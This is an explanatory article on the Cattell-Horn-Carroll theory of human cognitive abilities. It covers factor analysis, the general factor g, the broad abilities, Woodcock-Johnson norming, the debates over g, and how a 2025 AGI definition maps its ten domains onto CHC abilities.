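# The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence and its use in measuring AI systems

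## What the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory says

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory classifies human cognitive abilities at three levels. The top level is a single general factor, the middle level consists of broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and visual processing, and the bottom level consists of more than 80 narrow abilities, each tied to one kind of task. The theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, and is based on a century of correlations between people's scores on mental tests. Publishers now build most of the major individually administered intelligence tests around the classification, as McGrew (2023), one of its main editors, explains in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*. Since 2024, researchers have also used it as a template for testing AI systems, most prominently in the ten-domain definition of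 artificial general intelligence that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025.

### From correlations to factors

Suppose a few hundred people take four tests: vocabulary, general information, matrices (choosing the piece that completes a pattern of figures) and odd-one-out (finding the picture that breaks a rule). Each pair of tests has a correlation, r, between −1 and 1. It is 1 when scores on one test rise exactly in line with scores on the other, 0 when the two have no linear relation, and negative when people who do well on one tend to do badly on the other. The values below are invented, and round enough to check by hand.

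| | Vocabulary | General information | Matrices | Odd-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| General information | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Matrices | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Odd-one-out | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

Every value is positive, as in real tables. People who score above average on one cognitive test tend to score above average on the others, even where the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Kyllonen's *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, a chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives a strong example from PISA, the OECD's school survey, in which scores in mathematics, reading, science and problem solving correlate with one another at 0.8 to 0.9.

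The invented table also has some structure inside the positive manifold. The two verbal tests correlate more highly with each other than with the two reasoning tests, and the reasoning tests likewise go together. Factor analysis is the statistical method that turns such a pattern into a short description. The analyst supposes that a few unobserved variables, called factors, lie behind the scores, and writes each test score as a weighted sum:

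score = (a × general factor) + (b × group factor) + remainder

The weights a and b are the test's loadings. When scores are standardised and the factors are uncorrelated, a loading is the correlation between the test and the factor, and its square is the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for. The correlation between two tests is then the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor they share.

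This scheme fits the table's six correlations exactly, using three factors. All four tests have a loading of 0.63 on a general factor. The two verbal tests also have a loading of 0.45 on a verbal factor, and the two reasoning tests have the same loading on a reasoning factor. Tests from different pairs share only the general factor, so they correlate at 0.63² ≈ 0.40. Tests in the same pair share a second factor, which adds 0.45² ≈ 0.20 and brings their correlation to 0.60. The remaining 40% of each test's variance is specific to that test, and part of it is measurement error.

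Real data never fit so neatly, so software looks for the loadings that come closest to reproducing the observed table. The analyst must then decide how many factors to keep and what to name them. Carroll, who did more of this work than anyone, regarded it as a blend of art and science, according to McGrew.

The general factor has the symbol g. McGrew defines psychometric g statistically: of all the factors that an analyst can extract from a set of cognitive tests, it is the one behind the largest share of the variation that the tests have in common. A simple calculation shows how large that share can be. It uses the first principal component, a close relative of the general factor: the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of their total variance as any one sum can. Take K standardised tests, each with variance 1, and let every pair correlate at r. By symmetry all the tests get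 the same weight. The plain sum of the scores has variance K from the tests themselves plus r for each of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs, or K(1 + (K − 1)r) in all. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, so each weight is 1/√K, and this divides the variance by K. The first component therefore has variance 1 + (K − 1)r, out of a total of K, and its share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If ten tests all correlate at 0.4, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.4)/10, or 46%, of the total variance, and each of the other nine accounts for 6%. If the tests were uncorrelated, each component would account for 10%. A correlation of 0.4 is modest, since one score accounts for only 16% of the variance in another, yet the first component is almost eight times the size of the next. The first component dominates as long as the correlations are all positive, even if they aren't high. The component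 slightly overstates what the tests have in common, because it includes a little of each test's own variance. In a factor model of the same tests, each has a loading of 0.63 on g, so g accounts for 40% of the variance.

According to Kyllonen, the general factor, g, accounts for 30 to 70% of the variance between people in any test score, though individual tests can fall outside that range. McGrew analysed 46 tests taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19 and found loadings on g from 0.25 to 0.86, which means g accounted for 6% to 74% of a test's variance. Loadings were at least 0.50 on 35 of the tests, and the highest were mostly on tests of acquired knowledge or reasoning.

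### How the theory came together

The British psychologist Charles Spearman first noted the positive manifold in 1904, in scores on tests that were mainly school tasks. He explained it with one general factor, plus something specific to each test. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone gave a broader set of tests to a larger group of college students and in 1938 reported seven narrower factors, including verbal comprehension, spatial visualisation, perceptual speed and reasoning. Later analysts showed that the two results are compatible, because a single test score can depend on a general factor, a narrower factor and something specific to the test.

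The number of factors researchers could find also depended on which tests existed, because factor analysis can only recover distinctions that are built into the battery, the set of tests that people take together. During the Second World War, psychologists in the US Army Air Force tried to write a test for every mental function they could think of, from mechanics and foresight to spatial orientation. In the 1950s, J. P. Guilford added measures of creativity.

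In the early 1940s Cattell, a former student of Spearman's, split general ability into fluid and crystallized intelligence, writing that "adult mental capacity is of two kinds" (quoted in *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)*). Fluid intelligence, now usually called fluid reasoning (Gf), is the capacity to solve new problems that learned routines do not solve. Crystallized intelligence, now called comprehension-knowledge (Gc), is the knowledge and verbal skill that a person acquires from a culture, largely through schooling. The two correlate highly in people, and Kyllonen mentions that one reason may be that students use reasoning to build up their verbal knowledge. However, fluid ability peaks at an earlier age than crystallized ability.

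Horn, Cattell's student, later added six broad abilities to Gf and Gc: short-term memory, fluency of retrieval from long-term storage, processing speed, visual processing, auditory processing and quantitative knowledge. His model had about 80 primary abilities below these eight. He put no general factor above the broad abilities and considered g a statistical abstraction, not an ability.

Carroll reached a similar list by reanalysing other researchers' data. Over about a decade he collected more than 460 datasets of test correlations, published over most of a century, and analysed them all with one family of methods. He then matched the resulting factors across studies, relying on what Kyllonen calls "informed but subjective judgements" about the content of the tests. His book *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) arranged the factors in three layers, called strata, with g at the top and eight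 broad abilities beneath it. Carroll also wrote there that the Cattell-Horn model "appears to offer the most well-founded and reasonable approach" then available, and he agreed with it on most of the broad abilities but not on g.

The merger of the two models began with the practical needs of test development. In March 1986 Carroll, Horn and the test author Richard Woodcock met in Dallas. Their meeting led to a revised Woodcock-Johnson battery, published in 1989, which was the first individually given cognitive battery organised along Cattell and Horn's lines. By 1999 the publisher was preparing the third Woodcock-Johnson and the fifth Stanford-Binet, and the tests' overlapping staff and consultants needed a common name for the model behind both. Woodcock persuaded Horn and Carroll to accept "Cattell-Horn-Carroll". The first formal definition appeared in the manual of the third Woodcock-Johnson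 in 2001, and a 2009 editorial by McGrew in the journal *Intelligence* introduced the term into research. McGrew, who worked with both men, compares the union to an arranged marriage. Horn and Carroll were both annoyed that others read the name as a sign of full agreement, and McGrew now recommends the plural, "CHC theories". Disputes over g and the number of factors continue, but the shared classification can be used without settling them.

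### The three strata and the broad abilities

Narrow abilities make up stratum I, broad abilities stratum II, and g stratum III. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* (2025) puts the number of narrow abilities identified so far at more than 80. In a matrices test, for example, the examinee finds the rule in a pattern of figures. Scores on it correlate especially well with scores on other rule-finding tasks, and the factor these tasks share is the narrow ability of induction. Induction correlates in turn with other kinds of reasoning, such as drawing deductions from stated premises, and the factor they share is the broad ability of fluid reasoning. Fluid reasoning correlates with comprehension-knowledge, visual processing and the other broad abilities, and g represents what they all have in common.

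The table below lists the broad abilities in the current version of the theory, which W. Joel Schneider and McGrew published in 2018. Most of the definitions and tasks paraphrase Riverside Insights' *Test Descriptions*, the publisher's guide to the fifth Woodcock-Johnson battery, or the battery's technical summary, *WJ V Technical Abstract* (LaForte, Dailey and McGrew, 2025). The battery has few or no tests for the sensory and motor abilities at the bottom of the table, so the tasks listed for those are typical laboratory ones.

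| Broad ability | Plain definition | One narrow ability | Sample task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (Gf) | Solving unfamiliar problems by reasoning | Induction | Choose which of four pieces completes a grid of figures |
| Comprehension-knowledge (Gc) | Knowing and using the language and common knowledge of one's culture | Lexical knowledge | Give a word with the same or the opposite meaning |
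| Domain-specific knowledge (Gkn) | Mastery of special fields that not everyone is expected to know | General science information | Answer a factual question about science |
| Quantitative knowledge (Gq) | Learned mathematics: symbols, operations, procedures | Mathematical achievement | Work out written sums of rising difficulty |
| Reading and writing (Grw) | Skill with written language | Spelling ability | Write down dictated words |
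| Working memory capacity (Gwm) | Holding information in mind for some seconds and working on it | Auditory short-term storage | Repeat a list of unrelated words in order |
| Long-term storage, or learning efficiency (Gl) | Taking in new information so that it is there later | Meaningful memory | Hear a short story and retell it in detail |
| Retrieval fluency (Gr) | Getting stored information out quickly | Ideational fluency | Name as many members of a category as possible in one minute |
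| Visual processing (Gv) | Perceiving visual patterns and transforming them in the mind | Visualization | Pick the puzzle pieces that together form a given shape |
| Auditory processing (Ga) | Telling sounds apart and handling them in the mind | Phonetic coding | Hear separate speech sounds and blend them into a word |
| Processing speed (Gs) | Doing easy tasks fast under sustained attention | Perceptual speed | Mark pairs of identical numbers in rows for three minutes |
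| Reaction and decision speed (Gt) | Responding quickly to a single stimulus | Simple reaction time | Press a key as soon as a light comes on |
| Psychomotor speed (Gps) | Moving the body fast | Writing speed | Print the letters of the alphabet for 30 seconds |
| Psychomotor ability (Gp) | Moving with precision, coordination or strength | Multi-limb coordination | Keep a pointer on a moving target with hand and foot controls |
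| Olfactory ability (Go) | Perceiving and remembering smells | Olfactory memory | Recognise an odour from an earlier trial |
| Tactile ability (Gh) | Perceiving and judging by touch | Tactile sensitivity | Tell whether one or two points are touching the skin |
| Kinesthetic ability (Gk) | Sensing the position and movement of one's own body | Kinesthetic sensitivity | With eyes closed, return an arm to an earlier position |

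Some of these abilities are easy to confuse. Comprehension-knowledge covers what everyone in a culture is expected to know, such as where to find a common object, while domain-specific knowledge covers what only some people set out to learn. *Intelligence across humans and machines* lists foreign languages, geography, mechanical knowledge and lip-reading among the narrow abilities in domain-specific knowledge. *Adding a Piece to the Puzzle* groups both abilities with Gq and Grw as acquired knowledge. Number ability involves both knowledge and reasoning. Knowing how to do long division belongs to Gq, while working out the rule behind an unfamiliar series of numbers also requires Gf.

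Three rows cover memory. Working memory holds what is in immediate awareness, long-term storage keeps information that has left awareness and must be recalled later, and retrieval fluency is the speed of that recall. The choice of working memory task matters because, as Kyllonen notes, repeating seven to nine digits in the order heard seems to involve a different ability from repeating them backwards, which requires storing and processing at once. Riverside Insights accordingly treats working memory capacity as short-term storage combined with control of attention. Examiners measure processing speed (Gs) over a minute or more of continuous easy work, and reaction speed (Gt) in fractions of a second.

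Carroll listed eight broad abilities, and textbooks of the 1990s and 2000s usually gave nine or ten: Gf, Gc, Gq, Grw, short-term memory (Gsm), long-term storage and retrieval (Glr), Gv, Ga, Gs and sometimes Gt. The 17 abilities in the table differ from that list of ten in four ways. Short-term memory became working memory capacity. Glr was split into Gl and Gr, because factor analyses over the past 15 to 20 years repeatedly separated how well people store new material from how fast they produce old material. Domain-specific knowledge was added as a separate ability. The sensory and motor abilities, which Carroll had left out as outside the cognitive field, were also added.

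The longer list is also less settled. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* describes a diagram of the latest model with 17 broad abilities, three of which, including tactile ability, are unconfirmed. It also reports that leading CHC researchers think the evidence may support as many as 20. The table leaves out emotional intelligence (Gei), which Schneider and McGrew also proposed as a broad domain. A July 2026 meta-analysis, *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, still gives the number as 17. The main refinements since 2018 have come with the new Woodcock-Johnson. LaForte and colleagues report that its data support dividing working memory into auditory and visual capacities. They also propose a new narrow ability, speed at retrieving words by their sounds, and prefer the name "long-term storage" for what Schneider and McGrew called learning efficiency.

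### The Woodcock-Johnson battery and the IQ scale

The fifth edition of the Woodcock-Johnson (2025), a battery of 60 tests for people from age 4 to over 90, turns a classification of abilities into a set of scores. Fourteen of the tests form the standard cognitive battery, with two tests combined into a score for each of seven broad abilities: Gc, Gf, Gv, Gl, Gr, Gwm and Gs. Spatial Relations and Block Rotation, for instance, make up the score for visual processing. The achievement tests cover Gq and Grw, and a supplementary library holds the tests of auditory processing. Two tests per ability are better than one because a single test always measures something besides its target. Verbal Analogies, in which the examinee completes a comparison such as "A is to B as C is to …", draws on both vocabulary and reasoning and is classified under both Gc and Gf.

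The overall score, General Intellectual Ability, gives equal weight to eight tests, one from each of the seven pairs plus Verbal Analogies. In the previous edition the weights varied with age, but when the test's developers reanalyzed the older data, they found that weighted and unweighted totals correlated almost perfectly. The previous edition's total also included an auditory test, which they removed partly because users complained that it lowered the scores of people with poor auditory processing. They replaced Number Series with Matrices as the main reasoning test because weak mathematics seemed to be mistaken for low general ability. They added Verbal Analogies to give Gf and Gc more influence. In their data this test had the highest median loading on g, 0.72, which means that g accounts for about half of its variance.

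A raw score, such as 32 correct answers, means nothing until someone compares it with other people's scores. The comparison group supplies the norms. For the fifth Woodcock-Johnson, the publisher tested 5,837 people in the United States between February 2022 and August 2023, choosing them to resemble the population in region, sex, ethnicity, race and education. No one sat all 60 tests. Each person took about a third of them, in roughly three hours, and the researchers estimated the missing scores statistically. The norms give the average and the spread of scores at each age, and the usual conversion to the IQ scale is

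IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − mean) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the mean. If ten-year-olds average 24 correct answers on a test with a standard deviation of 5, a ten-year-old with 32 correct is 8/5 = 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the score becomes 100 + 15 × 1.6 = 124. If the scores follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, about 95% of ten-year-olds score lower. If sixteen-year-olds average 32 on the same test, a sixteen-year-old with 32 correct scores 100. The 100 and 15 are conventions, and the scale has no zero point that represents an absence of ability.

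In practice the makers of the Woodcock-Johnson refine this formula. They convert the number of correct answers to a scale that allows for the difficulty of the items. They then use the median at each age instead of the mean, with separate standard deviations for the upper and lower halves of the distribution, because scores do not always spread evenly on both sides of the median. According to LaForte and colleagues, the team ordered the sample by age, computed these figures for overlapping blocks of 250 people, drew smooth curves through the results and then adjusted the curves by hand where necessary. One of its checks was whether the 10th and 90th percentiles were near 81 and 119, as they would be in a normal distribution.

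Combined scores need their own norms, because an average of IQ-style scores is not an IQ. Suppose someone scores 115, one standard deviation above the mean, on each of eight tests that all correlate with each other at 0.4. Averaging 115 across eight tests is rarer than scoring 115 on one. The total of the eight standardised scores has a standard deviation of √(8 + 56 × 0.4), or about 5.5, by the rule for the variance of a sum. This person's total of 8 is therefore 1.45 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a combined score of about 122. Similarly, eight scores of 85 combine to about 78.

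Each score also has some measurement error. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that does not come from this error. The typical error in IQ points is 15 × √(1 − reliability). The median reliability of the eight-test total is 0.97, which implies an error of 2.6 points. Verbal Attention, a single working-memory test with a reliability of 0.80, has an error of 6.7 points, so a five-point gap between two people on that test is weak evidence of any difference between them.

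### What a factor describes

The correlations, factors and norms are all based on differences between people. If everyone in a sample gained ten points on the vocabulary test, the correlations and factors would stay the same. Factor analysis also cannot detect an ability that everyone has equally. For example, nearly every adult can follow a simple spoken request, which takes a great deal of mental work, but if all adults got full marks on a test of this ability, their scores would have no variance and could not correlate with scores on any other test. The list of broad abilities therefore describes how people differ on the tests that psychologists have devised, and it may omit things that every human mind does.

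A factor also does not have to match any single process in the mind. *Intelligence and Cognitive Development* makes this point about both general and group factors, which record that many tasks rank individuals in a similar way. McGrew distinguishes psychometric g from what he calls theoretical g, the still unidentified biological mechanism or mechanisms that produce it. The positive manifold would also appear if each test drew on an overlapping sample of many small mental elements, as the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916, or if separate abilities formed a network. Carroll thought that factor analysis was most informative when it separated two tests. He took a lack of correlation between people's scores on two tasks as a sign that the underlying processes were probably different, but he was much more cautious about concluding from a correlation that the processes were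 the same.

Researchers cannot extract a factor from one person's results, because factors are derived from correlations across many people. A child's fluid reasoning score of 124 shows where the child stands on that factor relative to others of the same age, but not how the child solved the problems.

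## How well the theory is supported in people

Hendrycks and colleagues based their definition of AGI on CHC theory, which they call the "most empirically validated" model of human cognition. That description covers three claims with very different evidence behind them: that people's scores on cognitive tests correlate positively, that the tests cluster into CHC's broad abilities, and that g and the broad abilities are real causes inside a person.

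The positive correlations between scores on different cognitive tests are the best-supported part of the theory. Researchers have found them across test batteries, populations and cultures, and the first principal component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in a battery (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). The theory's critics accept these findings but dispute the broad abilities and the meaning of g.

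### Evidence for the broad abilities

Carroll's reanalysis is still the largest body of evidence for the list. His datasets came from many researchers, so no single team's choice of tests could have produced the factors that kept recurring. Horn, who disagreed with him about g, compared the book to Mendeleev's periodic table. However, Carroll alone decided which factors from different studies were the same. He was disappointed that the first reviewers did not tell him what was wrong with the book, and he published his own critique. According to McGrew, others published detailed critiques only about 20 years after the book, when Carroll had died.

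*Cattell–Horn–Carroll abilities and cognitive tests* (Keith and Reynolds, 2010) reviewed 20 years of factor analyses of individually administered intelligence tests. It concluded that the theory explains the factors in most of these tests well, including older editions that were not based on it. The older editions matter because critics call the support for the theory circular, since the Woodcock-Johnson's developers designed their battery around the theory and then used its data to support the theory. McGrew, one of those developers, accepts the gist of this criticism for the early years but thinks it no longer matters. He points to a later analysis of six batteries, taken by more than 3,900 people, which supported the theory's classification of 65 out of 66 tests.

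That was a confirmatory analysis, in which researchers specify in advance which tests belong to which factor and then check the fit with the data. A good fit means that the CHC grouping is compatible with the data, but another grouping may fit as well. Exploratory analyses leave more of the grouping to the data and give less tidy results. Carroll and McGrew began one on 46 Woodcock-Johnson tests in May 2003, weeks before Carroll's death, and McGrew completed it in 2022 with a confirmatory model based on their results. Most tests, but not all, loaded on the factors the theory assigns them to. Two visual tests, Picture Recognition and Visual Closure, loaded on the learning factor. Understanding Directions, mainly a working memory test, loaded 0.40 on fluid reasoning. Processing speed split into a cognitive and an academic factor, which McGrew had to merge again in two alternative models because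 they correlated negatively.

Stefan Dombrowski and colleagues, who are critics of the theory, analysed school-age data from the fourth edition of the Woodcock-Johnson test and did not find all of the broad abilities that its publisher reports. McGrew, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, attribute this mostly to the critics' method, which gives g a central place and leaves less for the broad abilities to explain.

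### What is left of a broad score without g

Gary Canivez and colleagues have made the most persistent case against using the broad abilities in practice. They argue that a battery can measure g reliably in one person, but that psychologists should stop interpreting its broad scores because those scores add too little information beyond g.

The invented four-test example from the previous section illustrates the argument. Each verbal test had a loading of 0.63 on g and 0.45 on a verbal factor, and the two tests correlated at 0.6. Adding their standardised scores gives a verbal total with a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2. Of this, g contributes (0.63 + 0.63)² ≈ 1.6 and the verbal factor (0.45 + 0.45)² ≈ 0.8. The remaining 0.8 is error or variance specific to each test. So half of the variance in the verbal total comes from g, and only a quarter comes from verbal ability distinct from g.

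In real test batteries, the share of a total score's variance that comes from the broad ability itself, separate from g, varies widely between abilities. In McGrew's analysis of 46 tests, two of the main reasoning tests, Concept Formation and Analysis-Synthesis, had loadings of 0.54 and 0.18 on fluid reasoning, separate from g. If each also has a loading of 0.70 on g, fluid reasoning accounts for about 16% of the variance in their total, and g for 62%. Four reasoning tests in that analysis had g loadings at least that high. Processing speed accounts for a much larger share. Three of its tests had loadings of 0.68, 0.57 and 0.79 on the speed factor, which contributes (0.68 + 0.57 + 0.79)² ≈ 4.2 to the variance of their total. The total of three standardised scores cannot have a variance above 9, so the speed factor accounts for at least 46% of it, whatever the tests' loadings on g.

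Carroll noticed the same difficulty with fluid reasoning, which he called "inherently difficult to measure reliably independently of its dependence on g". In a large multi-battery study by Caemmerer and colleagues (2020), fluid reasoning had the strongest loading on g of any broad ability and no significant variance of its own. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More than "just 1 g"?*, cite this result to support a speculative theory of two general factors, but the result does not depend on that theory. But in a version of McGrew's analysis with g above the broad abilities, fluid reasoning had a loading of 0.83 on g, lower than comprehension-knowledge (0.89), reading and writing (0.88), quantitative knowledge (0.88) and working memory (0.85).

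Defenders of the broad scores reply that a small share of variance can still be useful. Keith, Reynolds and others have found that some broad abilities predict achievement in particular school subjects even after controlling for g. McGrew and colleagues add that nobody has settled how large such an effect must be to matter in practice. They also object that Canivez's group uses models that assume a dominant g. But separate scores have a problem under any model, because McGrew's loadings imply that fluid reasoning and comprehension-knowledge correlate at 0.83 × 0.89 ≈ 0.74, so each accounts for more than half of the variance in the other.

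### A test of the broad abilities with no g in the model

McGrew and colleagues then tried a method with no general factor. They used the scores of 3,258 people aged 9 to 19 on 20 tests from the fourth Woodcock-Johnson. For each pair of tests they estimated a partial correlation, the correlation that remains when the other 18 tests are held constant. The result is a network in which the tests are points and the partial correlations are links of different strengths.

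About half of the 190 possible links between tests had a strength of 0.05 or less. The strong links mostly joined tests of the same broad ability. For example, the link between Oral Vocabulary and General Information was 0.47. The tests formed seven clusters, which matched fluid reasoning, comprehension-knowledge, visual processing, auditory processing, working memory, retrieval fluency and processing speed.

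However, the researchers had picked the tests they judged to be the purest measures of each ability. They left out Number Series, a standard reasoning test, and both of the battery's tests of learning efficiency. When they added Number Series and two mathematics tests, Number Series had links of 0.27 and 0.29 with the mathematics tests but only 0.06 and 0.09 with the other reasoning tests. On a simplified map of this larger network, the three working memory tests no longer formed a connected group. Adding the two learning efficiency tests also made the clusters less clear. The study is good evidence that well-chosen tests cluster as the theory predicts, but weaker evidence that any test labeled with a CHC ability measures that ability.

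The method also cannot show that g does not exist. Holding 18 varied tests constant removes most of what all the tests have in common, which takes g out of the data before the search for clusters begins. McGrew and colleagues compare the method to factor models that remove g first.

### Horn and Carroll on g

Horn considered g a statistical abstraction, while Carroll thought it might reflect something biological that affects how quickly and efficiently a person processes information.

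In his last published analyses, in 2003, Carroll found a large general factor in each of two sets of tests from the revised Woodcock-Johnson, one of 16 tests and one of 29. He argued that it was hard to see the two general factors as different, even though the broad factors beneath them differed. He therefore saw no sound basis for Horn's denial of g. As stronger evidence of the same kind, Krakauer cites correlations above 0.95 between general factors from independently built test batteries.

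This agreement is weaker evidence for a single cause than it seems. If two batteries have ten tests each, every test has a variance of 1, and all 20 tests correlate at 0.4, then each battery's total has a variance of 10 + 90 × 0.4 = 46. The covariance between the two totals is 100 × 0.4 = 40, so they correlate at 40/46, or 0.87. With 50 tests in each battery, the correlation is 0.97. Two large batteries will rank people in nearly the same order whenever the tests all correlate positively, whatever the reason for the correlations.

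Comparing how well the two models fit does not settle the dispute either. Nine broad abilities have 36 correlations among them. A model like Horn's estimates each correlation separately, while a model with g above the broad abilities derives all 36 from nine loadings. The model with g is simpler, but the model without it always fits at least as closely because it has more freedom to match the data. Researchers can choose the simpler model without believing that g is a cause.

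Carroll was less certain that g is a real ability than his reputation suggests. McGrew quotes him asking, after his 1993 book, whether g was "merely a mathematical artifact", and conceding that nobody had yet shown it to be a true ability independent of more specific ones. Cattell rejected a single g in favour of several general capacities, such as reasoning, memory and speed, each of which plays a part in most cognitive tasks.

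### How tests can correlate without a common cause

Horn's position requires another explanation of the positive manifold, and psychologists have proposed several. The oldest is Thomson's sampling theory, in which two tests correlate because they use overlapping samples of the mind's many small elements.

An example with only 20 mental elements is enough to show this. In this example, people's levels vary by the same typical amount on every element, and the elements are uncorrelated. Each test uses ten elements, and a person's score is the sum of their levels on those ten.

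| Elements | Vocabulary | General information | Matrices | Odd-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| 3, 4 | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| 5, 6 | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| 7, 8 | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 9, 10 | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| 11, 12 | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| 13, 14 | ✓ | | | |
| 15, 16 | | ✓ | | |
| 17, 18 | | | ✓ | |
| 19, 20 | | | | ✓ |

The correlation between two tests is the number of elements they share, divided by ten. Vocabulary and general information share six elements (1 to 4, 9 and 10), so they correlate at 0.6. Vocabulary and matrices share four (1, 2, 5 and 6), so they correlate at 0.4. All six correlations, calculated this way, exactly match the invented table in the previous section. Factor analysis therefore gives the same result as before, including a general factor with a loading of 0.63 on every test. Yet nothing in this imaginary mind corresponds to g, because no element contributes to all four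 tests and the elements are unrelated to one another. A single general ability could produce the same correlations, so an analyst cannot tell from the correlations alone which kind of mind produced them.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, mutualism, in 2006. In their model, abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow during development. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations, which helps with reasoning, and a child who reasons well can work out the meaning of more new words. In a simplified version with two abilities, the level that each finally reaches is

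final level = own potential + m × (final level of the other ability)

where m is the strength of the help. If the two potentials are uncorrelated and vary equally between people, the final levels correlate at 2m/(1 + m²). With m = 0.2, that is 0.38, close to the correlation between different kinds of test in the example above. Here g is a summary of how far the whole system has developed, or in van der Maas's later words, quoted by Sarraf and colleagues, "an index variable without a causal role".

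Process overlap theory, published by Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway in 2016, also begins with shared processes, but treats the executive ones, such as holding information in mind and controlling attention, as a bottleneck. Most tests need these processes whatever their content, along with processes specific to words, shapes or numbers. Suppose a person must complete both an executive step and a verbal step to solve a verbal problem. With an 80% chance on the first and 90% on the second, the person solves 72% of such problems. If the chance on the executive step falls to 30%, even perfect verbal skill cannot raise the total above 30%. The same weakness would also lower the person's scores on spatial and numerical problems, which makes scores on all three kinds of problem correlate.

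As Krakauer notes, g is a statistical regularity in all three accounts, not a single capacity that causes the correlations. There is still little evidence to favour one account over the others. In the 20-test network, three of the four tests with the strongest overall connections measured processing speed, working memory and retrieval fluency. McGrew and colleagues take this as a sign that control of attention may be central to intelligence, which would fit process overlap theory. But the most central test overall was Oral Comprehension, a language test, which the researchers had not expected. When McGrew built networks from combined scores for each broad ability, fluid reasoning was at the centre. An earlier network study of the same battery had put Number Series there, so the result depends on the choice of tests and is weak evidence about causes.

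Training studies also cast doubt on the idea that improving a central ability improves the others. McGrew and colleagues acknowledge that training attention and working memory mostly improves performance on tasks similar to the trained ones, and that researchers have not convincingly shown wider gains.

### Whether "most empirically validated" is accurate

The phrase is defensible as a description of a classification of human test scores. CHC is the most widely recognised such classification, and its main groupings recur in data from several publishers' tests. Anyone borrowing the theory can rely on the positive manifold in people, and on the major broad abilities as a guide to which tests will cluster together. In the network study, the battery's groupings for comprehension-knowledge and processing speed were the best supported. Learning efficiency was the least supported, and the researchers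 questioned whether the battery's two tests measure it properly. Fluid reasoning is also a real cluster, but in people it is hard to score separately from g.

The phrase is much harder to defend for a model of cognition, which would have to explain how people solve the test problems. McGrew and colleagues, who support the theory, write that researchers have not yet validated any comprehensive causal model of the CHC abilities. They suggest reading a broad score as a summary, like a student's grade average, which describes performance in many courses but doesn't cause any of the grades. They also write that "no single statistical structural model can claim preeminence", even among statistical descriptions of test scores.

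## Choosing which human abilities to test in a machine

CHC theory lists 17 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones, and none of the main AI tests based on it uses them all. Researchers have to decide which abilities to keep, which to merge, and whether to add others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, distinguishes these decisions from the credibility of the theory itself. Psychologists did not develop CHC theory to reach a verdict about AI, but researchers who adapt and weight it for machines make discretionary choices, which they should disclose.

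*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) explains that CHC's list of human abilities can help a tester avoid a battery made up of one familiar kind of task, even if AI systems do not share the human pattern of correlations between abilities. The abilities selected still need to cover whatever the final claim is about.

### The ten domains of the AGI definition

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at them. The paper divides these abilities into ten domains, and notes in its appendices match each domain to CHC abilities. McGrew is a co-author.

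| AGI domain | CHC broad ability | Examples of narrow abilities in the notes | Some parts with no match in the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Knowledge | Comprehension-knowledge (Gc), domain-specific knowledge (Gkn) | General verbal information, general science information | History |
| Reading and Writing Ability | Reading and writing (Grw) | Reading decoding, English usage | None |
| Mathematical Ability | Quantitative knowledge (Gq) | Mathematical knowledge, mathematical achievement | None |
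| On-the-Spot Reasoning | Fluid reasoning (Gf) | Induction, general sequential reasoning | Theory of mind, planning, adaptation |
| Working Memory | Working memory capacity (Gwm) | Memory span, attentional control | Spatial navigation, questions about long videos |
| Long-Term Memory Storage | Long-term storage (Gl) | Associative memory, meaningful memory | Recall of designs |
| Long-Term Memory Retrieval | Retrieval fluency (Gr) | Ideational fluency, naming facility | Avoiding hallucinations |
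| Visual Processing | Visual processing (Gv) | Imagery, spatial scanning | Recognising and captioning images |
| Auditory Processing | Auditory processing (Ga) | Phonetic coding, judging rhythm | Voice quality, natural conversation |
| Speed | Processing speed (Gs), reaction and decision speed (Gt), partly psychomotor speed (Gps) | Perceptual speed, simple reaction time | None |

Thirteen of the 17 broad abilities appear in the table. The missing four are smell, touch, the sense of one's own body, and psychomotor ability. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities because they wanted to measure a mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". The Speed domain still involves some movement, since one task is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 30 seconds. The AI system may use a virtual mouse because the definition does not assume that an AGI has a body.

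Some of the matches are loose. The notes link deduction problems to general sequential reasoning, a part of fluid reasoning, but they also link the whole Mathematical Ability domain to it. One visual working memory task is to edit a photograph, for instance by removing a dock and one of the birds. Its note names visualization, which CHC places under visual processing. The researchers acknowledge that the domains depend on one another and that many tasks draw on several at once.

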